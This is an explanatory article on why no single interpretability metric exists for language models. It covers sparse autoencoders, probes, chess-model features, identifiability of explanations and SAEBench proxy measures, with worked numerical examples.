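# Measuring Interpretability in Language Models: Why No Single Metric Exists, and What Board-State Coverage and Other Proxies Show

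## What does it mean to call a language model interpretable?

Interpretability is the effort to understand what a machine-learning model has learned and why it behaves as it does, rather than only observing its outputs. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Engineers write the training procedure, which then sets the millions or billions of internal numbers (the weights) that determine the model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

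Mechanistic interpretability studies the quantities a model computes between input and output. A model is interpretable in this sense if those quantities have a true description that a person can follow. Such a description may not exist. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they allow that some of a network's concepts may have no natural human description.

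### From text to activations

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single characters, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer and position in the text is called an activation. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) examines a small chess model trained on written records of games. That model has eight layers, and each activation has 512 entries.

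Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block carries information between positions, so that the activation at one word can reflect an earlier word. The other block, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the activation at each position separately. Neither block overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to the existing list. If h is the activation entering a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

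h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the starting list plus everything the blocks have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

The chess transcript "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" lists moves but not where the pieces stand. A model that predicts legal moves well probably computes something about the board, and if it does, the result must be somewhere in those 512 numbers, which is a reason to examine them. Each block adds its output to a running total, so what an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless a later block cancels it.

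### Why single neurons are hard to read

A natural first step is to examine the network's internal numbers one at a time. Inside an MLP block, the network applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately, and researchers call each of these numbers a neuron. Some neurons have an obvious meaning, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports finding a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. When one fires, a reader cannot tell from the neuron alone which of its triggers was present.

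The best-known explanation assumes that a model stores a concept as a direction, a fixed pattern across all the entries of an activation, rather than in a single entry. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, and that number grows exponentially with the dimension. If the directions can overlap slightly, a network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition.

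Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks small enough to draw can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features, of unequal importance, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

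Features arranged in the pentagon can interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 along each neighbour and −0.81 along each of the other two. A nonlinear filter called a ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a small offset before it can remove the 0.31s as well. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, each reads about 0.19 while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62, so the readout picks the wrong one. This interference does little damage if features are rare enough that they are seldom active together, which is why sparsity matters so much to the argument.

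Superposition is a popular idea, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not establish it, partly because they can occur without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that if perpendicular feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes, every neuron will respond to several features even though the directions do not overlap. They therefore define superposition by the directions themselves, which must overlap and yet allow a single decoder to read each feature back to a stated tolerance.

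Bricken and colleagues give another reason why a neuron may respond to more than one feature. In their example, a model has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, the average prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two of them, the error is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition. When the same team trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the neurons still responded to more than one feature.

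### Two ways to find a direction

If meaning lies along directions in a model's activations, researchers need a way to find those directions. Researchers who measure interpretability often use two tools for this, only one of which needs labeled data.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a named property from an activation. To build one for "there is a knight on f3", a researcher collects activations from many chess positions, labels each position yes or no, and fits one weight per activation entry, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. If the probe succeeds on positions left out of the fitting, the information is present in the activations and a weighted sum is enough to extract it. This does not show that the model uses the information, because, as Barez and colleagues note, an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing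 that no later layer uses. A probe also cannot discover a property that nobody thought to label.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b

Here each dᵢ is a direction of length one, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction in this activation (zero or greater), and b is a constant offset. An SAE feature, which some papers call a "latent", is one learned direction together with its strength on each input. The dictionary, the full set of features, is usually larger than the number of dimensions in the activation. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of a 512-neuron layer using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 in detail.

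The strengths come from an encoder, which multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds offsets and sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the exchange rate between them.

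Extreme values of λ show why both terms are needed. With λ at zero, an SAE with 1,024 features can reproduce a 512-number activation perfectly by giving each entry two features, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, but the dictionary is then just the original neurons again. With λ very large, every feature strength falls to zero and the SAE returns the same constant for every input. Useful dictionaries lie somewhere between, though no value of λ is correct in itself. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), raising λ increases sparsity but loses information, while lowering it improves accuracy but makes the features harder to interpret.

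Researchers want to limit the number of active features, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The standard SAE therefore penalises the sum of the feature strengths instead. This penalty also reduces the strength of features that are plainly present, an effect called shrinkage. The feature directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could lower its penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long to compensate, with no gain in sparsity.

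Training rewards sums that are accurate and use few directions, but the objective doesn't include whether those directions mean anything to a person. Researchers hope that they will. After training, a person or another language model proposes a description of each feature, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

### What a score can be about

An interpretability score may describe a model, a method, or a single explanation. For a model, it measures how easy the network is to explain compared with others. For a method, such as an SAE or a probe, it measures whether the method finds what is in the network. For an explanation, it measures whether the explanation is true and whether a person can use it. People use the word "interpretability" for all three, but a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others.

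Karvonen and colleagues found a feature in their SAEs that detects a knight on f3 belonging to the player about to move. When the feature fired, the knight was there more than 95% of the time. The invented counts below illustrate the difference by showing how a similar feature might behave on 1,000 chess positions.

| | Knight on f3 | No knight on f3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 96 | 4 |
| Feature silent | 104 | 796 |

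Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 96 of 100, or 0.96. Recall is the share of true cases that set off the alarm, here 96 of 200, or 0.48. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.64 here. An ordinary average would be 0.72. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so it penalizes a feature that fires on every position. Such a feature would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.20, so its F1 would be 0.33, compared with an ordinary average of 0.60.

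The model does well on this one fact. Karvonen and colleagues report that linear probes accurately read the positions of pieces from the chess model, so the activation contains the knight's position in about the simplest form possible. The method does less well. Although the information was there to find, the SAE's best feature for the knight's position, assuming this is the best, misses 104 of the 200 cases. Other features may fire on some of those cases, which would improve the assessment of the dictionary as a whole but not of this feature.

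Anybody who knows the board can understand the explanation "this feature means a knight on f3", and when the feature fires, the explanation is right 96 times in 100. But it is a poor guide to when the feature fires, since a person who relied on it would expect 200 firings and get 100. The real trigger may be narrower. The same researchers describe features that detect a combination, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3, and such a feature has high precision for the knight without high recall. A label that named the whole combination would then be more accurate but slightly less convenient.

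The table also cannot show how a feature affects later layers. Bricken and colleagues consider a decomposition useful only if we can interpret both what makes a feature fire and what it does to later layers, and if the two interpretations agree. Testing this requires changing the feature's strength and checking whether the predicted moves change accordingly. Shi and colleagues likewise note that a network may not use a feature even if it is easy to describe in words. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches the computation the model performs. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often show that their explanations are understandable but pay less attention to whether they are faithful, which favors explanations that are persuasive over ones that are true.

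Measuring whether an explanation is useful to people requires a separate test with human participants. Barez and colleagues propose one in which people predict what a model will do on new inputs, with and without the explanation, and the score is the difference in their accuracy. A perfectly faithful explanation would score zero on this test if nobody could follow it.

### Proxies, ground truth and construct validity

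The table was possible only because its columns can be filled in without relying on the model or the SAE. For example, replaying the moves shows whether a knight stands on f3. In this literature, ground truth means such an answer, and a ground-truth feature is a property or direction that the experimenter knows in advance and expects a good method to recover. That expectation is an assumption about the model, since the rules of chess determine where the knight is, but not how, or whether, a network represents it. Ordinary text comes with no list of such features, and Shu and colleagues say that evaluating SAEs is inherently difficult because these labels are missing.

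Researchers cannot measure interpretability directly, so they use proxies, which are quantities they can compute in its place. Two examples are the accuracy of an SAE's reconstruction and the number of features active at once. The F1 score of the knight feature is also a proxy. It is calculated against ground truth, but it measures how well the feature's activation matches a fact about the board and does not measure whether a person understands the feature. Karvonen and colleagues, who built their own measures on scores of this kind, say the usual proxies give only an estimate of how interpretable and comprehensive the learned features are.

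How well a metric estimates interpretability is a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing for whether a measure captures the concept it is meant to represent. Psychologists needed the term because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, only answers to test questions. A measure can be exact and repeatable and still lack construct validity. For example, two examiners will always agree on the number of words in a school essay, and that number probably rises somewhat with quality, but if a school graded by length, students could raise their grades by writing longer essays that were no better. An F1 of 0.64 is also exact and repeatable, since anyone who tests the same feature on the same 1,000 positions will get the same score. But calculating F1 cannot establish whether a feature that scored 0.90 would help a person understand the chess model any better.

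## Why is there no single agreed measure of interpretability?

Researchers can't judge whether a score measures interpretability until they agree on what interpretability is, and some have complained for at least a decade that there is no agreed definition. Other obstacles would remain even with a shared definition. Different methods produce different kinds of results, there is no known correct explanation of a language model to check those results against, and several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

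### One word for several aims

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton concluded from the literature that the term was ill-defined, not that everybody shared an unwritten definition. Some researchers meant transparency, an understanding of how the model works. Others meant post-hoc explanation, which is useful information about a prediction (such as a list of similar past cases) that need not describe how the model made it.

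Even transparency had several meanings. A model is simulatable if a person could work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training procedure behaves. These definitions can rank the same two models in opposite orders. A linear model, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, is more algorithmically transparent than a neural network, because mathematicians can prove that its training converges to a unique solution. But a person might work through a network with a few dozen weights in an afternoon, while nobody could work through a linear model with 100,000 inputs by hand. Whether linear models are more interpretable, as many people believe, depends on the definition, so Lipton asked that any claim about interpretability specify one.

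Lipton also notes that ordinary scores for a model need only its predictions and the right answers, so people who want an interpretation as well must care about something those scores miss. That makes a formula for interpretability hard to find. In one case Lipton recounts, a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. The pattern was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment would have given them less. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, likewise trace the need for interpretability to goals that people cannot fully write down and so cannot test for directly.

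This makes interpretability awkward, but not impossible, to measure. A researcher could count how many doctors spot the asthma problem with and without an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this application-grounded evaluation, in which experts do a real task. Human-grounded evaluation is cheaper and gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation. Functionally grounded evaluation replaces people with a formal proxy, such as the F1 score of the knight feature. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them.

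They also imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and performance on the task as entries. A single ranking would be enough if one method came top in every row, but they expected needs to differ between tasks. A doctor at a bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist studying a large data set may have days. Someone contesting a rejected loan wants the reason for one decision, and someone looking for bias wants the general pattern. They admitted that filling in the table would be expensive, because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

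Developers who build models to be interpretable still choose their own definitions. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. For any output, they want a user to be able to find out which parts of the input mattered, which human-understandable concepts contributed, and which training data resemble the output. They then set five conditions for what they call inherent interpretability:

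- **Nativeness:** the variables named in the explanation take part in computing the output.
- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes those variables.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for such changes.
- **Interpretation:** the descriptions given to people are accurate.
- **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the developers report the rest.

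Madsen and colleagues stress that a model can meet all five without being understandable throughout.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) instead measures interpretability by circuit size. The researchers trained transformers in which most weights are zero and gave them 20 simple Python tasks. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping its error at a fixed level. The small set of components and connections that remains is a circuit that performs the task. Their main metric is the geometric mean of the number of connections across the tasks, where fewer is better. One circuit, which closes a string with the correct type of quotation mark, has 12 components and 9 connections. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicts text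 equally well. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy" and spent roughly a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits to check that a person could follow it.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses an even smaller unit, the individual weight, and counts a weight as interpretable if it passes two complementary checks.

These scores can't be converted into one another. Steerling-8B's concepts sit in a module between the main body of the network and its output layer, so breaking the output down exactly into concepts need not make the circuits in the main body any smaller. A sparse model with tiny circuits doesn't help a user find similar training data. The aims vary, which is a good reason to expect several measures instead of one, but this doesn't explain why researchers lack an agreed measure for each aim.

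### Five dimensions on different scales

There is no agreed measure partly because researchers developed their methods for different jobs and test each one on its own job. Barez and colleagues compare SAEs, circuits and steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers assess SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits by how much of a behaviour they reproduce, and steering vectors by how far the outputs change. All three can steer a model, but these scores don't show which does it best.

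Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every method on five dimensions, each with several possible metrics. The table gives one formula per dimension. S is the set of components under study, and M is the model's performance on the behaviour of interest. The effect s(S, x) is the drop in M on input x when a researcher replaces the activations of S with reference values, and a(S, x) is the importance the method assigned to S on that input.

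| Dimension | Question | One possible metric |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the components' real effects? | correlation, over inputs x, between a(S, x) and s(S, x) |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | (L_reconstructed − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated) |
| Stability | Do different random seeds give the same findings? | average of Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) over all pairs of runs i ≠ j |
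| Causal validity | Does the behaviour depend on the components? | 1 − (average M with S replaced) / (average M of the intact model) |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it) |

The completeness formula gives the loss recovered. Researchers measure the model's prediction error, L, with its original activations, with reconstructed activations, and with those activations knocked out. If the three errors are 3.0, 3.4 and 7.0, the loss recovered is (3.4 − 7.0) / (3.0 − 7.0), or 0.9. In the stability formula, Fᵢ is the set of features or circuits found in run i, and Align measures how similar two such sets are.

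A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Loss recovered usually lies between 0 and 1, but Barez and colleagues warn that it can fall outside that range. The human score is a difference between two probabilities, so its maximum depends on how well people do without help. Even within one dimension, the quantity measured depends on the method. Completeness is mostly about how well an SAE reconstructs activations, but for a steering vector it is about the range of relevant behaviours the vector affects, so a completeness score of 0.9 does not mean the same thing for both.

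Under their protocol, researchers first name the model, layers and behaviour they will study and decide what would count as success. They then choose baselines, such as random directions, single neurons or labelled probes, and run the method with different seeds and settings. Finally, they compute metrics for all five dimensions and report them all, along with the failures. This would make it harder to publish only the favourable numbers, a practice that Barez and colleagues list among the field's current problems.

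They acknowledge that their metrics are not the only correct ones and that the threshold for a good score may have no theoretical basis. Testing all five dimensions takes a lot of computation, and the human studies are slow, expensive and subjective. Results also depend on the task, so a method that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning. The protocol standardises what researchers report, but it doesn't determine which of two methods is better when each scores higher on a different dimension.

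### Why averaging does not help

One remedy is to combine the scores into a single number. Suppose that method P is thorough but hard to use, method Q is less thorough but easier to use, and each is scored from 0 to 1 on thoroughness and ease of use.

| | Completeness | Human use | Average with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Average with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
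| Method Q | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

P wins if completeness has a weight of 0.7, and Q wins if it has a weight of 0.4. The ranking changes at 4/7, or about 0.57. Experiments on P and Q can't show whether the weight should be above or below 4/7, because the weight expresses how much someone cares about each quality.

Even with equal weights, the result depends on the units. Suppose the human test asks for yes-or-no predictions and people without an explanation are right half the time, so an explanation can raise their accuracy by at most 0.5. If P raises it by 0.2 and Q by 0.4, dividing by that maximum gives the 0.4 and 0.8 in the table, and with equal weights Q wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If the researchers use the raw improvements instead, P wins by 0.55 to 0.50. Multiplying the scores would avoid the problem with units, but the researchers would still have to choose weights, this time as exponents.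 With exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, P wins again, by about 0.71 to 0.65.

If one method scores higher than another on every dimension, it ranks higher under any positive weights, so averaging the scores is unnecessary. If each method scores higher on some dimensions, the ranking depends on the weights, and the only good basis for choosing them is what the method will be used for. An engineer who feeds the results into an automatic monitor can give human use a weight near zero, but a doctor who has to read the results can't.

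### No answer key for language models

In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat older ones on an established benchmark, such as a set of correctly labeled photographs. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that interpretability lacks this pressure and has no clear signals of success. Researchers can check what they find in a chess model against the board, but ordinary text doesn't come with a comparable set of correct answers.

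Without ground truth, researchers can't check their proxies either. Madsen and colleagues note that SAEs trained from different random starting points produce different sets of features, and researchers have no reference for telling which set is more accurate. Reconstruction accuracy doesn't settle the question, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same data perfectly. For example, an activation made of 3 units of direction d₁ and 1 unit of direction d₂ is also made of 2 units of (d₁ + d₂) and 1 unit of (d₁ − d₂). Any mixture of d₁ and d₂ can be rewritten this way if negative strengths are allowed.

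An SAE selects between the two dictionaries by favoring few active features. If d₁ and d₂ seldom occur together, the dictionary containing them usually needs one term where the other needs two. That may well be the right choice, but it rests on an assumption about how the model stores information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) states more generally that if unknown concepts produce the activations through an unknown function, the activations alone do not determine the concepts.

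One way to address this problem is to specify the concepts before training. Madsen and colleagues annotated text with more than 33,000 concepts and trained their model to route predictions through them. This gives a known list of concepts for part of the model, but leaves a remainder that they don't explain. The labels can also mislead. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. Changing the variable has exactly the effect expected from the explanation, so a causal test doesn't reveal that the label is incomplete.

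Researchers have no known set of correct features to compare against. This is a serious obstacle to any score that requires such a comparison, but a smaller one for questions about cause and effect. If an explanation predicts what will happen when a researcher changes an activation, the researcher can make the change and compare the prediction with what the network does. However, more than one explanation may pass this test.

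### When several explanations fit equally well

Statisticians call a model identifiable if data could determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in the same sense, that is, whether only one explanation of a behaviour meets the usual standards. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

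Researchers enumerated a neural network's circuits and ran each one as if it were the whole network. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, the researchers looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) that were consistent with the activations. They found 45,543 readings in total, or about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching the network for groups of neurons that might carry out each algorithm's steps. To test a match, they copied internal values from the network's run on one input into its run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The success rate on this test is called interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 matches with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm. The network therefore had many explanations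 that passed the test perfectly, but most of them contradicted one another about what it computes or where.

It isn't clear how far this carries over to language models. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and every network had more than one. But the numbers fell when they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, though only up to four gates. A language model is much larger than these networks but also learns many more tasks, so the first trend suggests it would have more readings and the second suggests fewer. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that the problem might not arise in language models, but say that anyone who expects it to disappear with scale needs to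 show why.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of non-identifiability. One is underspecification, where the recorded data fit many explanations equally well, as with the two dictionaries built from d₁ and d₂. It mainly affects probes, SAEs and other methods that look for patterns in activations. The remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed, for example to sparse ones.

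Overdetermination means that the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects methods that remove or replace components. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two components A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The output always equals X. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the behaviour and may conclude that A is the circuit, while one who switches off A may conclude that the circuit is B. Barez and colleagues' metrics for causal validity also give conflicting results. A has a necessity score of 0 because removing it doesn't change the output, but a sufficiency score of 1 because it works alone.

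Choosing the simplest explanation makes things worse here. It eliminates the full description, which includes both A and B, and leaves a tie between the explanation that contains only A and the one that contains only B. No impartial rule can break the tie, because A and B play identical roles. Another experiment does help. If researchers hold X at 0 and force A to 1, the network outputs 1. The explanation that contains only B predicts 0, so it fails. Forcing B to 1 instead eliminates the explanation that contains only A, leaving the full description. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

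### Is a measure for a declared task enough?

In the A and B example, the set of acceptable explanations changed when the researcher asked more questions of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* builds a general account on this. An explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network when somebody wants to answer certain questions about it. An interpretability task then has three parts: a distribution μ over the questions (or queries), a class E of admissible explanations, and an error measure D. The quality of an explanation e is its average error,

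L(e) = average, over queries q drawn from μ, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation is the member of E with the lowest L. The task is identifiable if only one member has that lowest L, counting members as the same if they differ only in ways the researcher has agreed to ignore. If even the lowest L is high, no explanation in E describes the network well.

Familiar scores are special cases. Linear probe accuracy uses queries about what the activations contain, linear classifiers as explanations, and classification error for D. A common circuit score uses queries about what the network does when a researcher disables everything outside the circuit, parts of the network as explanations, and the difference between output distributions for D. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L for another choice of the three parts. A probe's 0.9 and a circuit's 0.9 therefore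 measure different things and are unlikely to share a scale.

This framing also supports the best case against pessimism. No explanation is correct for every purpose, but once a researcher has fixed μ, E and D, the network determines which explanation does best. Researchers who declare the same task can compare their results without agreeing on what interpretability means. A researcher can still pick a task that suits a favourite method, but others can criticise a declared choice. Removing queries also won't make an ambiguous result look unique, because if at least one explanation answers every query correctly, asking fewer queries never reduces the number of perfect explanations.

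There is some evidence that evaluating methods on declared tasks works. Orgad and colleagues want to judge interpretability research by whether it changes people's decisions in areas outside interpretability. They cite AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models towards given concepts, on which plain prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods. That result is informative, and it did not require a definition of interpretability. But it concerns steering, and a method that steers poorly might still help someone diagnose an error.

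Other sciences manage with several measures. Materials scientists measure hardness and toughness separately, and they don't need an overall score for glass, which is hard but shatters easily. Méloux and colleagues offer a closer parallel from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. On this view, several explanations of a network are harmless if each lets people predict and control its behaviour. The parallel is only partly reassuring, because physicists know that their two formulations agree. But the explanations "A" and "B" agreed on every ordinary input and then gave different answers when a researcher forced one component to 1.

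Some researchers reject the idea that explanations depend so heavily on purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, so how well an explanation fits a model is well-defined. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that even if a network does implement one true algorithm, researchers still need evidence that singles it out. Both positions can be right, because a well-defined standard of fit would settle what counts as a faithful explanation, but researchers might still be unable to find the one that meets it. They would also still have to measure stability and human interpretability separately.

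A shared protocol and declared tasks would probably fix much of the confusion over incompatible scores, but they would do less to settle how to measure human understanding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes studies of human-facing usability from its framework because L measures fidelity to the network, not what people understand. The paper suggests designing E with human limits in mind, and cites evidence that people can mentally simulate models with only a few interacting components. Only experiments with a given group of users can establish the right limit for them.

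## Which substitute measures are used on language models, and how reliable are they?

Ordinary language models have no answer key, so researchers calculate scores from the activations, from the verdicts of a second language model, or from text in which people have labelled a few concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected eight such measures in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and used it to evaluate more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Their main comparisons use activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

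### Sparsity and reconstruction

L0 is the average number of SAE features with a strength above zero per activation. A low L0 keeps the description of each activation short, but a short description can still be useless. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 by giving every activation its own feature. The dictionary would then only be a list of the layer's activations.

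Rewarding a low L0 can also make features harder to interpret, through a problem called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one feature for pigs and one for mammals must activate both whenever the text mentions a pig. It can lower L0 without hurting reconstruction by adding the mammal direction to the pig feature and letting the mammal feature fire only on other mammals. The label "mammals" is then inaccurate, because the feature doesn't fire on pigs. The exceptions are often arbitrary. For example, a feature for words starting with S might miss 5% of them for no obvious reason. SAEBench has a separate score for absorption, based on first letters.

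Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that reproduces every activation perfectly scores 1, and one that returns x̄ for every input scores 0. The formula weights variation by its size, whether or not the model uses it. If 95% of the variation at some layer had no effect on later layers and the other 5% determined the next token, an SAE that reproduced only the unused 95% would score 0.95.

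Loss recovered avoids this problem because researchers run the model on the reconstructions. In the earlier example, the reconstructions raised the prediction error from 3.0 to 3.4, and the score was 0.9. Yet an increase of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct next token, on (geometric) average, only about two-thirds of the probability it gave before. The score is high because it compares this increase with the much larger one caused by knocking out the whole layer, which SAEBench does by setting the layer's activations to zero. If knocking out the layer had raised the error to 11.0 instead of 7.0, the same SAE would have scored 0.95.

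An SAE with no sparsity penalty can reconstruct activations perfectly by copying the original neurons, so developers compare SAEs at the same L0. Shu and colleagues list further checks, such as comparing the lengths of x and x̂ to detect shrinkage and counting how often each feature fires.

Karvonen and colleagues consider good reconstruction at a given L0 necessary but not sufficient. They tested a design called Matryoshka, whose training forces the first part of the dictionary to work as a smaller dictionary on its own. It reconstructed less well than several other designs, but at typical values of L0 it did best on five of the eight measures. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and made individual features easier to describe, but absorption got worse.

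### Automated interpretation scores

An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to label, so researchers use a language model to label them. SAEBench picks 1,000 features at random and gives the model passages that activate each one, with the relevant tokens marked. The model writes a description of the feature, such as "words for cheese". A language model acting as a judge then gets the description and 14 unmarked passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. Four of them do, including the two that activate it most strongly, and the other ten are random text. The score is the share of correct predictions.

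If none of the ten random passages activate the feature, a judge that always answers "no" will score 10/14, or 0.71, so a score of 0.8 is only slightly better. A description that is too broad can also score well. If a feature fires only on words for cheese but its description is "food", the judge will still get most passages right, because few random passages mention food. The test also measures only when a feature fires, not how it affects later layers.

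Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that a model's judgements correlate with people's, which gives some support for using a model as the judge. But they also note that the model's scores often fail to distinguish one SAE design from another.

### Tests with labelled concepts

Sparse probing tests whether a few SAE features capture a concept that people have already named, such as whether a text is in French or a product review is positive. Researchers average each feature's strength over a text and pick the k features whose averages differ most between examples with and without the concept. They then train a linear probe on only those features and test it on new texts. When k is 1, high accuracy means that a single feature is nearly enough to detect the concept. The original version in SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five data sets. A later version, sae-probes, has 113 data sets and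 chooses the probe's settings more carefully.

The probe learns its own cut-off, so it can score well even when the feature fires too often. A large dictionary is also more likely to contain a feature that correlates with the label by chance.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether researchers can remove a concept by switching off a few features. They start by training a biased probe. For example, they might teach it to recognise professions from biographies in which every doctor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so that it can succeed by detecting gender. They then find the N features most associated with gender, set them to zero and test the probe on balanced biographies:

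SCR = (A_after − A_biased) / (A_clean − A_biased)

A_biased and A_after are the probe's accuracy before and after the change, and A_clean is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. If these are 0.60, 0.67 and 0.95, SCR is 0.07/0.35, or 0.2. A low score is hard to interpret because the SAE may spread gender over more than N features, the features may also carry information about professions, or the researchers may have picked the wrong features.

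Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several probes, each trained to recognise a different profession. Researchers zero the N SAE features that matter most to one probe. TPP is the fall in that probe's accuracy minus the average fall in the others' accuracy. For example, if accuracy falls by 0.20 for the targeted probe and by an average of 0.05 for the rest, TPP is 0.15. A high score suggests that the SAE represents different professions with separate features. But if other features carry the same information as the zeroed ones, no probe loses much accuracy and the score stays near zero.

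RAVEL tests whether researchers can edit one fact without changing others. They run the model on text about Paris and text about Tokyo, copy the strengths of selected features from the Tokyo run to the Paris run, and let the model continue the Paris text. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, for example when the output places Paris in Japan. The isolation score measures how often other facts stay the same, for example when the output still gives French as the language of Paris. The final score, called disentanglement, is the average of the two.

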